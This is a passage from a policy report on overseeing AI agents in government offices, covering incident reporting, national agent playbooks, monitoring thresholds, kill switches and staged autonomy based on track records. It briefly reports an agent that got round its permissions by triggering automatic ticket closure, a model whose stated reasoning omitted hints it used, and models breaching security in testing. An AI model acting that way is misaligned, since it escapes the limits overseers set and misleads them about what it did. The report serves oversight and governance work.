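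The lack of public cases is weak evidence that government agents are safe. Many of these agents seem to do only simple work, but the Pentagon alone has more than 100,000, and it is hard to believe that none has broken a rule or nearly caused harm. More likely, agencies didn't notice such events, didn't call them incidents or didn't publish them.

### Where agencies can report now

Existing reporting channels are mostly for cyber-attacks and data breaches. US federal agencies report security incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and must also tell Congress about major ones. Australian organisations can call the Signals Directorate's cyber-incident line. In the UK, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Accidentally changing a record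 or sending a letter to the wrong person can count as a breach. If the benefits office were British, it would have until Sunday morning to report.

These reports go to a regulator or security agency, which may issue a general warning later. Another benefits office using the same model wouldn't normally see the reports. M-25-21's minimum practices don't include telling other agencies about incidents.

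The White House has started a separate process for AI companies. After Anthropic's disclosure, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said companies must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan reports that its statement specified no penalties. Hoefer writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The process is for AI laboratories, so it may not cover an agency whose own agent confuses two claimants.

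Public databases reach more people but contain less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary. The summary helps people find the case, but another agency would need to know the model version, the cause and the fix.

### What stops agencies from sharing

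Unclear definitions are one obstacle to reporting. The voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA define an "SI control incident" as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, so it is not a control incident if small print in a tenancy agreement causes the benefits agent to enter a false address. The confusion over names might not qualify either, because the office told the agent to change addresses and it chose the wrong person. Staff who have to settle such questions before reporting an incident may decide not to report it.

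Fear of blame also discourages reporting. The manager who reports 34 wrong addresses may have to explain them to a minister or in court, which she could have avoided by never looking for them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the website of a company that sells AI software, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That may encourage companies to report, but it doesn't help a civil servant worried about her job.

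Agencies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report can show attackers an unrepaired flaw or reveal a claimant's circumstances. Contracts can also prevent sharing if the supplier treats its logs or model changes as confidential. The benefits office should make sure its contract lets it tell other public bodies which model version failed, what went wrong and how it was repaired.

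### A shared government channel

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the UK government create a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services. Hoefer argues more broadly that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record. The benefits office could report on one page, without any personal details, that the new model confuses people with the same name and that a date-of-birth check stops it. Other offices with that model could test for the fault the same afternoon.

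Aviation offers a way to reduce the fear of blame. Pilots and other staff in the United States can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Similarly, a body that doesn't punish agencies or control their budgets could run the channel for reporting problems with AI agents.

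One objection is that confidentiality could protect a careless agency from the people it harmed. This is a good reason to keep the duty to tell claimants, and their right to appeal, separate from the reporting channel. Another objection is that a database of weaknesses would attract attackers. The operator could warn affected agencies privately and publish the details after the repair, though anyone who broke into the database before then would still learn a lot.

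A new channel would also add paperwork for staff who may already have to report to a security agency and a privacy regulator. In the US, the task force is still discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Meanwhile, a 2015 law on sharing cyber-security information is close to expiring. A single form that went to every relevant body would reduce the work, but those bodies would first have to agree on definitions.

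Ranking agencies by their incident totals would penalize those that check their agents carefully, because they will report more incidents than those that don't. Making reports compulsory wouldn't solve this, because agencies can't report what they haven't noticed, and some would write as little as the rule allowed. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and invite confidential reports of near misses. The operator should publish causes and repairs, but not rankings.

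## Writing and using a shared playbook

If one office reports that a new model confuses claimants with the same name, other offices can learn which fault to look for. They still have to decide who will run the test, how many cases to try and when to pause the agent. A shared playbook could spare them some of that work. Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and Singapore have all published guidance on agents, but an office would have to add a lot before its staff could follow any of it.

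### Four national guides

Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the management of federal departments, wrote the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The guide adds two principles to the government's existing ones for AI. "Bounded autonomy" means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. "Recoverability" means staff can pause an agent and quickly return it to a safe state. The guide also illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of arranging a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the highest, the agent monitors people's calendars and can reschedule meetings by itself within set limits.

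On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital projects, announced an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI (DTA, 2026). DTA's *Introduction* lists 25 new criteria, on subjects from an agent's memory to its monitoring, and the addendum sorts them into what agencies "must" do and what they "should" do. The "must" criteria are weaker than the word suggests, because DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* calls the document "best practice guidance", though DTA expects agencies to apply it. DTA only "encouraged" agencies to begin using the parent standard, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*.

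The United Kingdom has a general AI playbook and some shorter papers on agents. Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) describes the playbook's ten principles, its advice on building and buying AI, and the checklist in each section, all meant for civil servants in both technical and non-technical jobs. In April 2025, the Government Digital Service added four papers on agents to its *AI Insights* series. The paper most relevant to an ordinary office covers "integrated agents", which staff configure for themselves in everyday software, much as the Pentagon's staff do.

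Singapore's guide is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the country's technology and media industries. It is for any organisation that deploys agents, public or private. A minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

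| | Canada | Australia | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Treasury Board Secretariat | Digital Transformation Agency | Government Digital Service | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Date | No date given | June 2026 | Playbook February 2025; agent papers April 2025 | January 2026; version 1.5 in May 2026 |
| Legal force | Guidance, alongside a binding directive on automated decisions | Best practice that DTA expects agencies to apply | Guidance | Voluntary |
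| Intended reader | Federal departments and employees | Agencies exploring, building or using agents | Civil servants; the agent papers are more technical | Any organisation deploying agents |
| Autonomy | Four levels; read-only where possible | Limited planning under human approval or supervision | Simple, predictable tasks first; no critical decisions without a human expert | Four levels of human involvement |
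| Monitoring | Security, accuracy and staff over-reliance, with spot checks | Continuous, for each agent and the whole system | Monitoring and audits; details vary by department | Alert thresholds, each with a matching response |
| Approval | Before a change to a record, unless it is low-impact and easily reversed | Review at key stages; intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions | A manager approves the agent in writing before launch | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
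| Shutdown | A switch outside the agent and a recovery plan | Kill switches and rollback, to requirements the agency sets | No procedure in the integrated agents paper | Pause after serious alerts; terminate after a catastrophic failure |

The guides can lead to different answers about the same agent, even though they look similar in a table. Suppose the benefits office wants its agent to update addresses by itself for claimants paid by bank transfer. Under the Canadian guide, a person should confirm the change unless its impact is "demonstrably low" and it is "trivially reversible". So the office would have to show that no important letter goes out before staff can correct a wrong address.

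The Australian addendum allows people to supervise an agent without approving each action, but DTA's *Background* gives entitlements as an example of a sensitive matter that needs approval first. A change of address can affect an entitlement without deciding it. The British paper reserves "critical decisions" for human experts but doesn't define them. IMDA lists "editing of sensitive data" among the actions that may need approval, and a home address could easily count as sensitive data.

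On a strict reading, the Canadian and Singaporean guides could require a caseworker to approve all 20,000 changes a month (an invented figure), while the British paper might require no approvals after launch. Because respected guides could differ this much, the office has to work out for itself what would happen to a claimant after a wrong change.

Some of the most useful rules in these documents are small. The Canadian guide recommends pausing, reassigning or deactivating an employee's agents when the employee leaves. The British paper suggests that an agency might forbid agents from emailing reports to a group address, because the user can't know who is in the group. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when the human approver can't be reached. DTA's *Data* page bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until their data is good enough for the agent's level of autonomy.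 In the benefits office, such a check might have revealed how many claimants share a name before an agent started searching for them.

### Playbooks in the United States

In June 2026 GSA published a 37-page playbook on "elimination, optimization and automation". Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* describes how it guides a project from the first assessment through design to long-term upkeep, with templates for each agency to use. The playbook draws on work at GSA, NASA and the Education Department. It covers automating repetitive work in general, not agents in particular.

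The State Department's playbook is about generative AI. MeriTalk reports that it shares lessons from StateChat, a chatbot the department launched in 2024, which had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. The department describes its testing, training and rules for responsible use, and how it kept staff interested after launch. Multi-agent systems appear only in its plans.

GSA also runs a free course on agents. Its *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* describes nine weekly one-hour sessions, starting on 14 July 2026, based on a textbook for federal employees. The topics include evaluation, reliability and safety. Participants must be comfortable with technical material at the level of an intermediate software engineer, so the course might suit whoever builds the address agent. The caseworker who approves the agent's changes and the programme owner who accepts the risk would need different training.

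The Urban Institute, a think tank, has a guide that is closer to the needs of state and local agencies. Its *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: define a purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. It has separate guides for agents that staff use and agents that the public deals with, and a part on what kind of review different changes to an agent need. Levinson (2026), in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*, says the playbook helps agencies maintain agents as well as prepare for them. The institute has no authority over any agency, so the playbook would be binding only if a state adopted it.

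The US doesn't appear to have a government-wide playbook for agents, though agencies may have unpublished internal ones. M-25-21 sets requirements for AI in general, the six agencies' guidance covers security, and the practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA cover incidents. A federal programme owner therefore has to combine several documents. Agencies have also lacked central direction on narrower questions. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity.

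### Turning an instruction into a procedure

DTA's *Monitor* page requires agencies to "continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with its environment". It lists 13 things that this may include, from watching for changes in an agent's goals to setting alerts for high processor use. However, it specifies no owner, threshold or frequency, so an agency could buy a dashboard, never look at it and believe that it had complied.

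The benefits office could turn part of the instruction into the following procedure (all the figures are invented).

| Part | Procedure for the address agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The quality officer, or the duty manager when she is away |
| Measure | Wrong addresses in a random sample of 150 changes that the agent made last week |
| Frequency | Every Monday, with the result by Tuesday evening |
| Threshold | Three or more wrong |
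| Action | Check another 300 of last week's changes by Thursday evening; if five or more are wrong, pause the agent and start the incident plan |
| Record | Both results, the case number of each error and the time of any pause |

The thresholds depend on the agent's usual error rate, 0.5% in this example. At that rate, a sample of 150 contains three or more errors in about 4% of weeks, so about twice a year staff would check the extra 300 cases and probably find nothing unusual. Both samples would reach their thresholds by chance only about once in 26 years, so the quality officer can pause the agent without worrying much about a false alarm. If the error rate rose to 3%, she would have about a 79% chance of pausing the agent after the first week.

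If the error rate only doubled to 1%, the first sample would reach its threshold 19% of the time, so the office still needs to combine samples over several months. A weekly sample also isn't continuous, so the office needs fixed rules that check every action on the days in between, and each rule needs its own owner and response. One sentence in a national standard can become five or six procedures.

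A good way to judge a playbook is to give a page of it to people who didn't help write it. Two capable managers who read DTA's sentence would probably act quite differently, but with the table they would do nearly the same thing. The table would also let an auditor check on Wednesday whether the quality officer had done her job. The procedure is specific enough to test and correct, because the office will have the records to choose a better threshold if three turns out to be a bad one.

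DTA couldn't have set a threshold of three in a national standard, because the standard has to cover an agent that sorts press cuttings as well as one that changes benefit records. The right threshold depends on the volume of work, the usual error rate and how much harm a mistake would do. But a shared playbook could supply the blank table, a completed example and the calculation behind the threshold. IMDA offers partial guidance. It suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review, halting the agent after serious ones until a person has looked, and considering termination after a catastrophic failure. An agency would still have to decide which alerts are serious.

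Worked examples need scrutiny too. In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, an agent drafts replies to the public and supposedly cannot change a ticket's status. During a busy period it causes tickets to close anyway, in a system where certain replies can close a ticket automatically. The safeguards detect this, and employees reopen the cases. The Secretariat presents the episode as a success for careful design, which is fair with respect to detection. But the agent had found a way around its permissions, and a more useful example would have shown somebody switching off the automatic closure.

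### Adapting a playbook

An office can begin by crossing out the parts it doesn't need. The address agent works alone, so the Australian advice on conflicts between agents doesn't apply. Other parts need more detail. DTA's *Design* page recommends setting minimum technical requirements for kill switches but doesn't suggest any. The benefits office might require the claimant database to reject the agent's requests within one minute of a caseworker pressing the pause button.

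The next step is to add local law, particularly if the playbook comes from another country. DTA's *Decommission* page tells agencies shutting down a system to remove or repurpose the tools and logs unique to each agent. A US benefits office that simply deleted the logs could break the Federal Records Act, so its version should name the archive that takes them and the date when deletion becomes lawful. A British office that borrowed the Canadian guide would have to replace the reference to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making with the UK's rules on automated decisions.

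Someone then has to test the playbook. The Canadian guide suggests three measures of whether the safeguards work: the time it takes to pause the agent, the time it takes to fix the problem, and the number of cases affected. The benefits office could give the playbook to a night manager who has never seen it and time her response. If she loses 20 minutes because the page includes the instruction "contact the system owner" but no phone number, the office has found a fault that people who know the number would not have noticed by rereading the playbook.

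Sometimes an office will have good reason not to follow an instruction. For example, the benefits office might decide not to confirm address changes for claimants paid by bank transfer, because that would take 1,900 hours a month (an invented figure). It should record the reason, who approved the departure, when the approval expires and what it does instead, such as holding back letters with personal details for three days after a change. Otherwise, auditors and the next programme owner can't tell a considered decision from an oversight.

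Some events should prompt an early review of those decisions. IMDA's list includes a model update, a modified tool, worse performance and a change in the law. IMDA recommends a light review for small changes, such as rewording an instruction, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. The benefits office's incident with shared names shows why a new model needs a full review.

The people who use a playbook should be able to change it. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through a protocol called MCP. It learned that people approving the agents' commands had too much to read, and that its planned route to outside tools was too complicated. For the second phase, which extends the agents to other agencies, GovTech simplified the route and let users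 run some commands in a sandbox without constant approval. IMDA published these lessons in version 1.5, so another agency can start with the simpler arrangement.

The benefits office could likewise contribute the date-of-birth check from its own incident, which would suit any playbook for agents that search personal records.

### Evidence that playbooks change practice

Governments mostly measure their playbooks by whether they have published them. The Government Digital Service lists the UK playbook, an online knowledge hub and a new ethics framework as progress on its roadmap, but gives no figures on whether departments have changed how they work. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has 62,000 users, which is evidence that it is popular, but not that another agency has changed anything after reading the playbook.

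GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, said the agency was more than halfway to its goal of saving and automating 1 million hours of work. Washington Technology credits the playbook's framework with helping to save hundreds of thousands of hours. However, GSA also had a target, senior sponsors and a formal programme, which another agency wouldn't get by downloading the 37-page playbook. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much the framework contributed. The hours saved also don't show whether the automated work was correct.

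GSA's shared AI service, USAi, may affect agencies more directly than GSA's guidance does. Lynch said that GSA had signed 24 agreements with agencies for the service and 40 more were in progress. If a shared platform gives every agent its own identity and log by default, an agency that uses it gets both even if its staff haven't read a playbook.

Experience with binding rules suggests that publishing a playbook achieves little on its own. M-25-21 is a White House instruction with a deadline, yet agencies' inventory entries were incomplete for most of their high-impact systems in operation. In 2022, Stanford University researchers looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out the AI requirements in one law and two executive orders, and could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, but agencies have even less reason to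 follow a voluntary playbook.

The best evidence on written procedures comes from surgery, because hospitals count deaths. When eight hospitals in different countries introduced a World Health Organization checklist for operating teams, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Ontario later had all its hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. A study of 101 of them found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals had reported almost complete compliance. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve because they were safer to begin with, but the results also fit the idea that a checklist does little unless a team takes it up with training and support, even if staff report having completed it.

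Governments could test a playbook for agents in much the same way. They could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of offices, and to the other half six months later. Before the second half received it, an outside team would ask every office to pause an agent and would plant some errors for reviewers to find. If 30% of offices could pause an agent within five minutes without the playbook and 60% could with it (both figures are invented), the trial would need about 42 offices in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for one city, but a national government could run the trial.

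### Objections to shared playbooks

Guidance on agents goes out of date quickly. IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2026 and replaced it four months later, after comments from more than 60 companies. The new version updates its reference to the identity standard OAuth from 2.0 to 2.1. It also expands the advice on checking human reviewers from a brief call for regular audits to specific measures, such as how often reviewers reject an action. The British guidance has changed nearly as fast. The introduction to Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* traces the series to a January 2024 framework on generative AI. The AI Playbook updated that framework 13 months later, and the first papers on agents followed within another ten weeks.

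Some parts of a playbook go out of date more slowly. The need for a named person who can stop the agent will probably outlast all nine software products that DTA's *Background* page gives as examples. An agency can keep product names and protocols in an appendix with its own review date. Numbered versions also help. IMDA lists what changed in version 1.5, so an agency can update only the affected pages of its own playbook.

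Another worry is that staff will meet formal requirements without doing the work behind them. In GSA's course on agents, for example, participants must submit three short quizzes during each live session to earn credit, but their answers don't have to be correct. The quizzes are a reasonable way to take attendance, but a manager shouldn't treat the certificate as proof that somebody can supervise an agent.

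Better measures can also become box-ticking exercises. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but if the benefits office set a target rate, caseworkers could meet it by rejecting a few good changes. Tests with planted errors are harder to pass with paperwork. Tick-boxes still suit simple facts that people forget, such as whether the pause procedure includes the deputy's phone number.

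Companies that sell AI also help write the advice on how to use it. The contributors to the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, alongside public bodies and universities. In version 1.0 of Singapore's framework, all five suggested readings on testing and monitoring came from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic or IBM. GSA's automation playbook names two executives of a private firm, Management Science & Innovation, as its authors, though GSA officials sponsored it and supplied expertise. DTA recommends that agencies set up a "control tower" for their agents, and ServiceNow uses the same term for what it recommends to US agencies. The shared term doesn't show that ServiceNow influenced DTA's standard, and DTA says that naming a technology doesn't imply endorsement.

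Suppliers often know how their products fail, so excluding them would make the advice worse, but their interests are most visible in what they leave out. Government Transformation Magazine's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government* describes a workshop for British civil servants that the magazine ran with a technology company, with talks by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. James Lowe of Anthropic argued that departments move fastest when they have worked out "who is allowed to say yes". He has a point, since many agencies haven't settled who is responsible for their agents. But a playbook also has to establish who may say no and who may stop the agent later. Reviewers with nothing to sell should look for such gaps and ask whether a cheaper control would do the same job as each product.

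Guides also contradict each other, and occasionally themselves. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* page requires people either to approve an agent's actions or to supervise it with the power to intervene. DTA's *Background* page adds a third mode, in which people only audit the agent periodically and sample its actions afterwards, so an office that planned to rely on sampling couldn't be sure it met the standard. Other contradictions are only apparent. Government Digital Service's *AI Insights Agentic Workflow* describes systems designed to make decisions on their own, while its companion paper forbids critical decisions without a human expert. These are compatible because the first describes what the technology can do and the second limits how officials may use it.

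DTA recommends capturing a model's step-by-step reasoning to explain its decisions, but IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. That warning fits the experiment in which a Claude model usually failed to mention the hints it had used. An office can follow both by storing the reasoning as evidence for an investigator, while relying on tool calls and repeated tests to establish the cause.

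DTA and the Canadian guide also differ on how to stop an agent. DTA describes a supervisor agent that can trigger a kill switch when a threshold is breached, while the Canadian guide calls for a switch outside the agentic system. The benefits office could have both, as long as the external switch still works when the supervisor agent fails. If the office has to choose between two instructions, it should follow the one that leaves a claimant better off when the agent is wrong, and record the choice with its other departures.

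## Using track records to decide whether to extend an agent's authority

After several months of good Monday checks, the programme owner at the benefits office will want to let the address agent do more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving agents autonomy in stages and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand their scope and when to withdraw authority after failures. They leave each organisation to decide how much evidence to require before increasing an agent's authority, how long to wait and which failures should reverse the increase.

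### Four steps for the address agent

The office could extend the agent's authority in four steps (all the figures in this plan are invented).

| Step | What the agent may do | Minimum period | Evidence for moving up | Result that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft only | Propose an address; a caseworker reads the document and enters the change | One month | At most two wrong in 630 random drafts | One serious failure, such as opening an unrelated record: back to pre-launch testing |
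| 2. Act with approval | Change an address once a caseworker agrees | Three months | At most two wrong in 1,260 random proposals | Six or more wrong in a month's sample of 420: back to step 1 |
| 3. Act alone on reversible cases | Change addresses for claimants with typed documents and bank transfers | Six months | At most two wrong in 1,260 proposals for each new kind of case | Both weekly samples over their thresholds: back to step 2 |
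| 4. Act alone more widely | Also handle handwritten documents and other kinds of case that passed | Review every year | None, because caseworkers keep approving cheque cases | The same weekly result for one kind of case: that kind goes back to step 2 |

The office needs stronger evidence as people check less of the agent's work. With at most two errors in 630 cases, it can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, which is good enough while a caseworker still reads every document. With at most two errors in 1,260 cases, it can rule out a rate above the caseworkers' own 0.5% with the same confidence.

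The office needs minimum periods because the agent would produce 1,260 proposals in a day and a half. That is too short a time to cover the end of term, when thousands of students move, or to learn which letters come back undelivered weeks later.

At step 2, staff have to score the agent's proposals before caseworkers correct them. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of addresses wrong and caseworkers catch two-thirds of those errors. About 33 of each month's 20,000 final addresses are then wrong. A manager who looked only at the final addresses might conclude that the agent no longer needed approval, and the number of wrong addresses would then triple to 100.

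The evidence also has to come from the kind of case that the next step adds. Getting addresses right, however often, would not justify letting the agent change bank details. Six months of handling typed tenancy agreements is poor evidence that the agent can handle handwritten ones, so caseworkers should keep approving the handwritten cases until the agent has passed a separate test on them. The agent can therefore be on step 3 for one kind of request and step 2 for another.

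One objection to this plan is that the first two steps save almost no staff time, because caseworkers still spend 2,000 hours a month reading every document. If 14,000 of the 20,000 requests qualify for step 3, review falls to about 710 hours, with 600 spent on the other 6,000 requests and the rest on alerts and random checks. At step 4 it falls to about 210. The office therefore pays for the agent for at least four months before it saves much time, and a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to skip ahead.

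Reducing an agent's authority can be harder than extending it. Returning 14,000 cases a month to human approval would take 1,400 hours, the work of more than eight full-time staff, and the people who used to do it may have moved to other jobs. A programme owner who expects a backlog may look for reasons to keep the agent's authority unchanged. The six agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which would take that decision away from the programme owner. The office would still need the manual backup plan it made for a shutdown.

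### What a useful track record contains

A second benefits office considering the same agent would want the evidence behind these steps. A useful track record has eight parts, shown here for the agent's first six months on step 3 (again with invented figures).

| Part | Example | Why another office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Address changes from typed tenancy agreements, for claimants paid by bank transfer | Its own cases may be harder |
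| Volume | 84,000 changes in six months | Rare failures appear only in large numbers |
| Model version | Model 5.1, office instructions 14 to 17 | Another version may behave differently |
| Permissions | Read one claimant's record, change one address field | Wider permissions allow worse failures |
| Error rate and method | 7 wrong in 3,600 random cases; staff outside the agent's team checked them | Counting complaints would give a much lower figure |
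| Incidents | One: during a failure of the postcode search, the agent guessed 12 addresses | It can test for the same fault |
| Staff time and cost | 710 hours a month, plus a supplier's fee of $9,000 | Savings depend on how much review remains |
| Comparison | Before the agent: 2,000 hours a month, 6 wrong in 1,200 random cases | An error rate means little without the old one |

The record should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can judge whether a difference could be due to chance. Here the agent's error rate is 0.19% and the caseworkers' was 0.5%, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the agent's favour about 8% of the time. The comparison is also unfair if the 1,200 earlier cases included handwritten documents, since the agent's cases didn't.

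Many agencies will struggle with the last row because they have never measured their own mistakes. When an agency's mistakes are measured, the error rate can be surprisingly high. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 40% of decisions in the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system are wrong. An agent with a 5% error rate would be far too unreliable for the address office but might greatly improve a process like workers' compensation.

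### What governments publish now

Few governments collect this information systematically. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found AI in use in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 countries. But according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*, only 28% of OECD countries systematically assess the financial and other effects of that use. One in four systematically checks whether finished digital projects delivered what they were supposed to. The OECD links weak measurement to the spread of pilots with little potential to grow.

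The US use-case inventory is good for finding agencies that have tried something similar, but it doesn't show how well their systems worked. Agencies answer questions about testing and monitoring, but they aren't asked for the error rates they found. Brookings notes that agencies report on themselves and that some entries have no permanent identifier, so nobody can reliably follow a use from one year to the next. Its researchers had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 of them. Of the uses with a listed stage, nearly 60% are pilots or haven't started, so they can't have much of a record yet.

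Track records should begin with pilots, but M-25-21 exempts small, short ones, so a pilot can end without producing the evidence needed for the next decision. Compliance has also been patchy. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites an earlier study that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the required inventory.

The UK's algorithmic transparency records contain more about each system. Central departments must publish one for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. A record describes the tool, its owner, its data, its risks and how people are involved, and the template has a field for the model's performance. But each record describes a system at one point in time. The one for GOV.UK Chat dates from before the chatbot's public launch, so another agency would still have to ask what happened after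 it.

Less information is available on the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a portfolio of British projects that other public bodies are meant to learn from. Pilots have included tools for planning decisions, tax compliance, probation casework and hospital discharge. The Government Digital Service lists milestones up to March 2026 on its roadmap page and describes projects as "already showing their potential". A hospital manager could use the page to find which team to phone, but for little else, because it gives no error rates, volumes or costs.

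USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, could produce much better evidence. Whitman describes a console in which agencies can run standard test suites on several commercial models, compare the outputs and export the results for auditors. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, is also standardising telemetry, the data that software automatically reports about its own operation. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, Bracken (2026) reports Palmer's complaint that separate pilots leave agencies "solving the same problems over and over and over again". If every agency's agent recorded the same fields, comparing two of them would be much quicker.

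But standard test suites have the same limits as public benchmarks. Agencies also don't have to share what they find. Whitman mentions sharing lessons and data as a possibility if agencies ask for it. And since September, agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus usage costs, which may keep out the small agencies that most need others' results.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services, lets one agency rely on an assessment that another has already accepted, though the second agency's own official still has to authorise the system. A newer track, 20x, speeds up the process for AI platforms. Agencies can reuse these assessments because they use the same cloud service and ask similar questions about it, such as how it encrypts data. But they may give an agent quite different jobs, so a FedRAMP authorisation covers only some of the security background in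 the eight-part track record.

### What pilots have measured

A pilot in Riverside County, California, resembles the first step of the address agent's plan. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed an agent that fills in benefit applications. A caseworker gives it the client's name and the form's web address. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases, fills in what it can and lists the fields it couldn't complete (Route Fifty, *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’*, 2025). The caseworker then reviews and submits the form.

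About a dozen staff took part in the project, which Google supported with a $1.5 million grant, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). They used the assistant on real families' applications. Nava (2026) presented the results at a webinar in August, but its announcement gives only the aims, which are to reduce paperwork and free up caseworkers' time. Another county most needs to know how many completed fields were wrong before and after review. Mistakes will soon cost states more, because each state's share of the cost of food benefits will depend on its payment error rate.

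Singapore's government and Google tested agents under tighter control in a sandbox that opened in August 2025. The sandbox was for what CSA Singapore calls computer-use agents, which operate software through the same screens a person would use. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* says the work lasted four months and covered three uses, including quality assurance testing. It reports efficiency gains, security weaknesses and privacy concerns. These findings are more useful for planning tests than as a track record.

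The firmest published numbers come from simpler assistants, and from one agent outside government. The table separates time saved from errors avoided.

| System | Time | Accuracy or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant for unemployment claims, Colorado | Four seconds faster, which could be chance | No clear difference from unaided drafts |
| Chatbot for caseworkers, Los Angeles | No firm result on workload | About 40% better, in an experiment with hypothetical questions |
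| AI tools in two Brazilian public bodies | Cases finished 18% and 50% sooner | One reported no AI problems; the other gave no count |
| Agent for managing login rules, in a simulation | 43% faster | 48% more accurate |

The Colorado trial has the best design for an agency to copy. Magesh and colleagues took 200 old claims and gave each to four adjudicators, two working with the AI tool and two without. In a blind review, quality-assurance staff found no clear difference between the two groups.

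They also compared the tool's unedited drafts with the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, and preferred the AI version by 54% to 31%. That comparison rests on only 90 judgements, but an agency that had made no other comparison would probably have bought the tool. That could have been a mistake, because adjudicators in the control group, who worked without AI, also produced better questionnaires than the old ones.

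This is a problem for the Brazilian figures, which compare the same offices before and after. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports that an internal control office cut its average processing time from 17.9 days to 14.7, and a second unit cut its time from 34 days to 17. Both had put staff through the same course and required human review. The training, the attention the offices received or a lighter caseload could account for some of the gain. The figures also lack a count of problems, which matters because closing a case in half the time is no improvement if the case comes back on appeal.

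The Los Angeles chatbot was tested in a live pilot as well as an experiment. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that 61 caseworkers in six organisations took part for 14 weeks. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. A tool can't correct many mistakes if staff consult it once a week, so an agency that saw only the accuracy result might overestimate how much the chatbot would improve its service.

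*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports speed and accuracy separately for an agent that helps administrators control who can log in to an organisation's systems. The gains in the simulation are large, though according to the paper, a live organisation could add frictions.

### Pooling results from several agencies

An office that can't check enough cases alone could combine its results with those of other offices. Suppose five agencies each check 600 random cases and find no errors. By the rule of three, each can rule out an error rate above about 0.5%. Combining their 3,000 cases lowers that limit to about 0.1%. For an office with 20,000 requests a month, this reduces the upper limit from about 100 wrong addresses a month to about 20.

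The lower limit applies to the average of the five agencies, so pooling can mislead. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean 0.1% at every agency, or no errors at four and 0.5% at the fifth. The pooled results can't distinguish these cases, because 3,000 clean runs are about equally likely in both. If the fifth agency has all the handwritten documents, it has learned nothing from the others' results, and its limit is still the 0.5% it could establish by itself.

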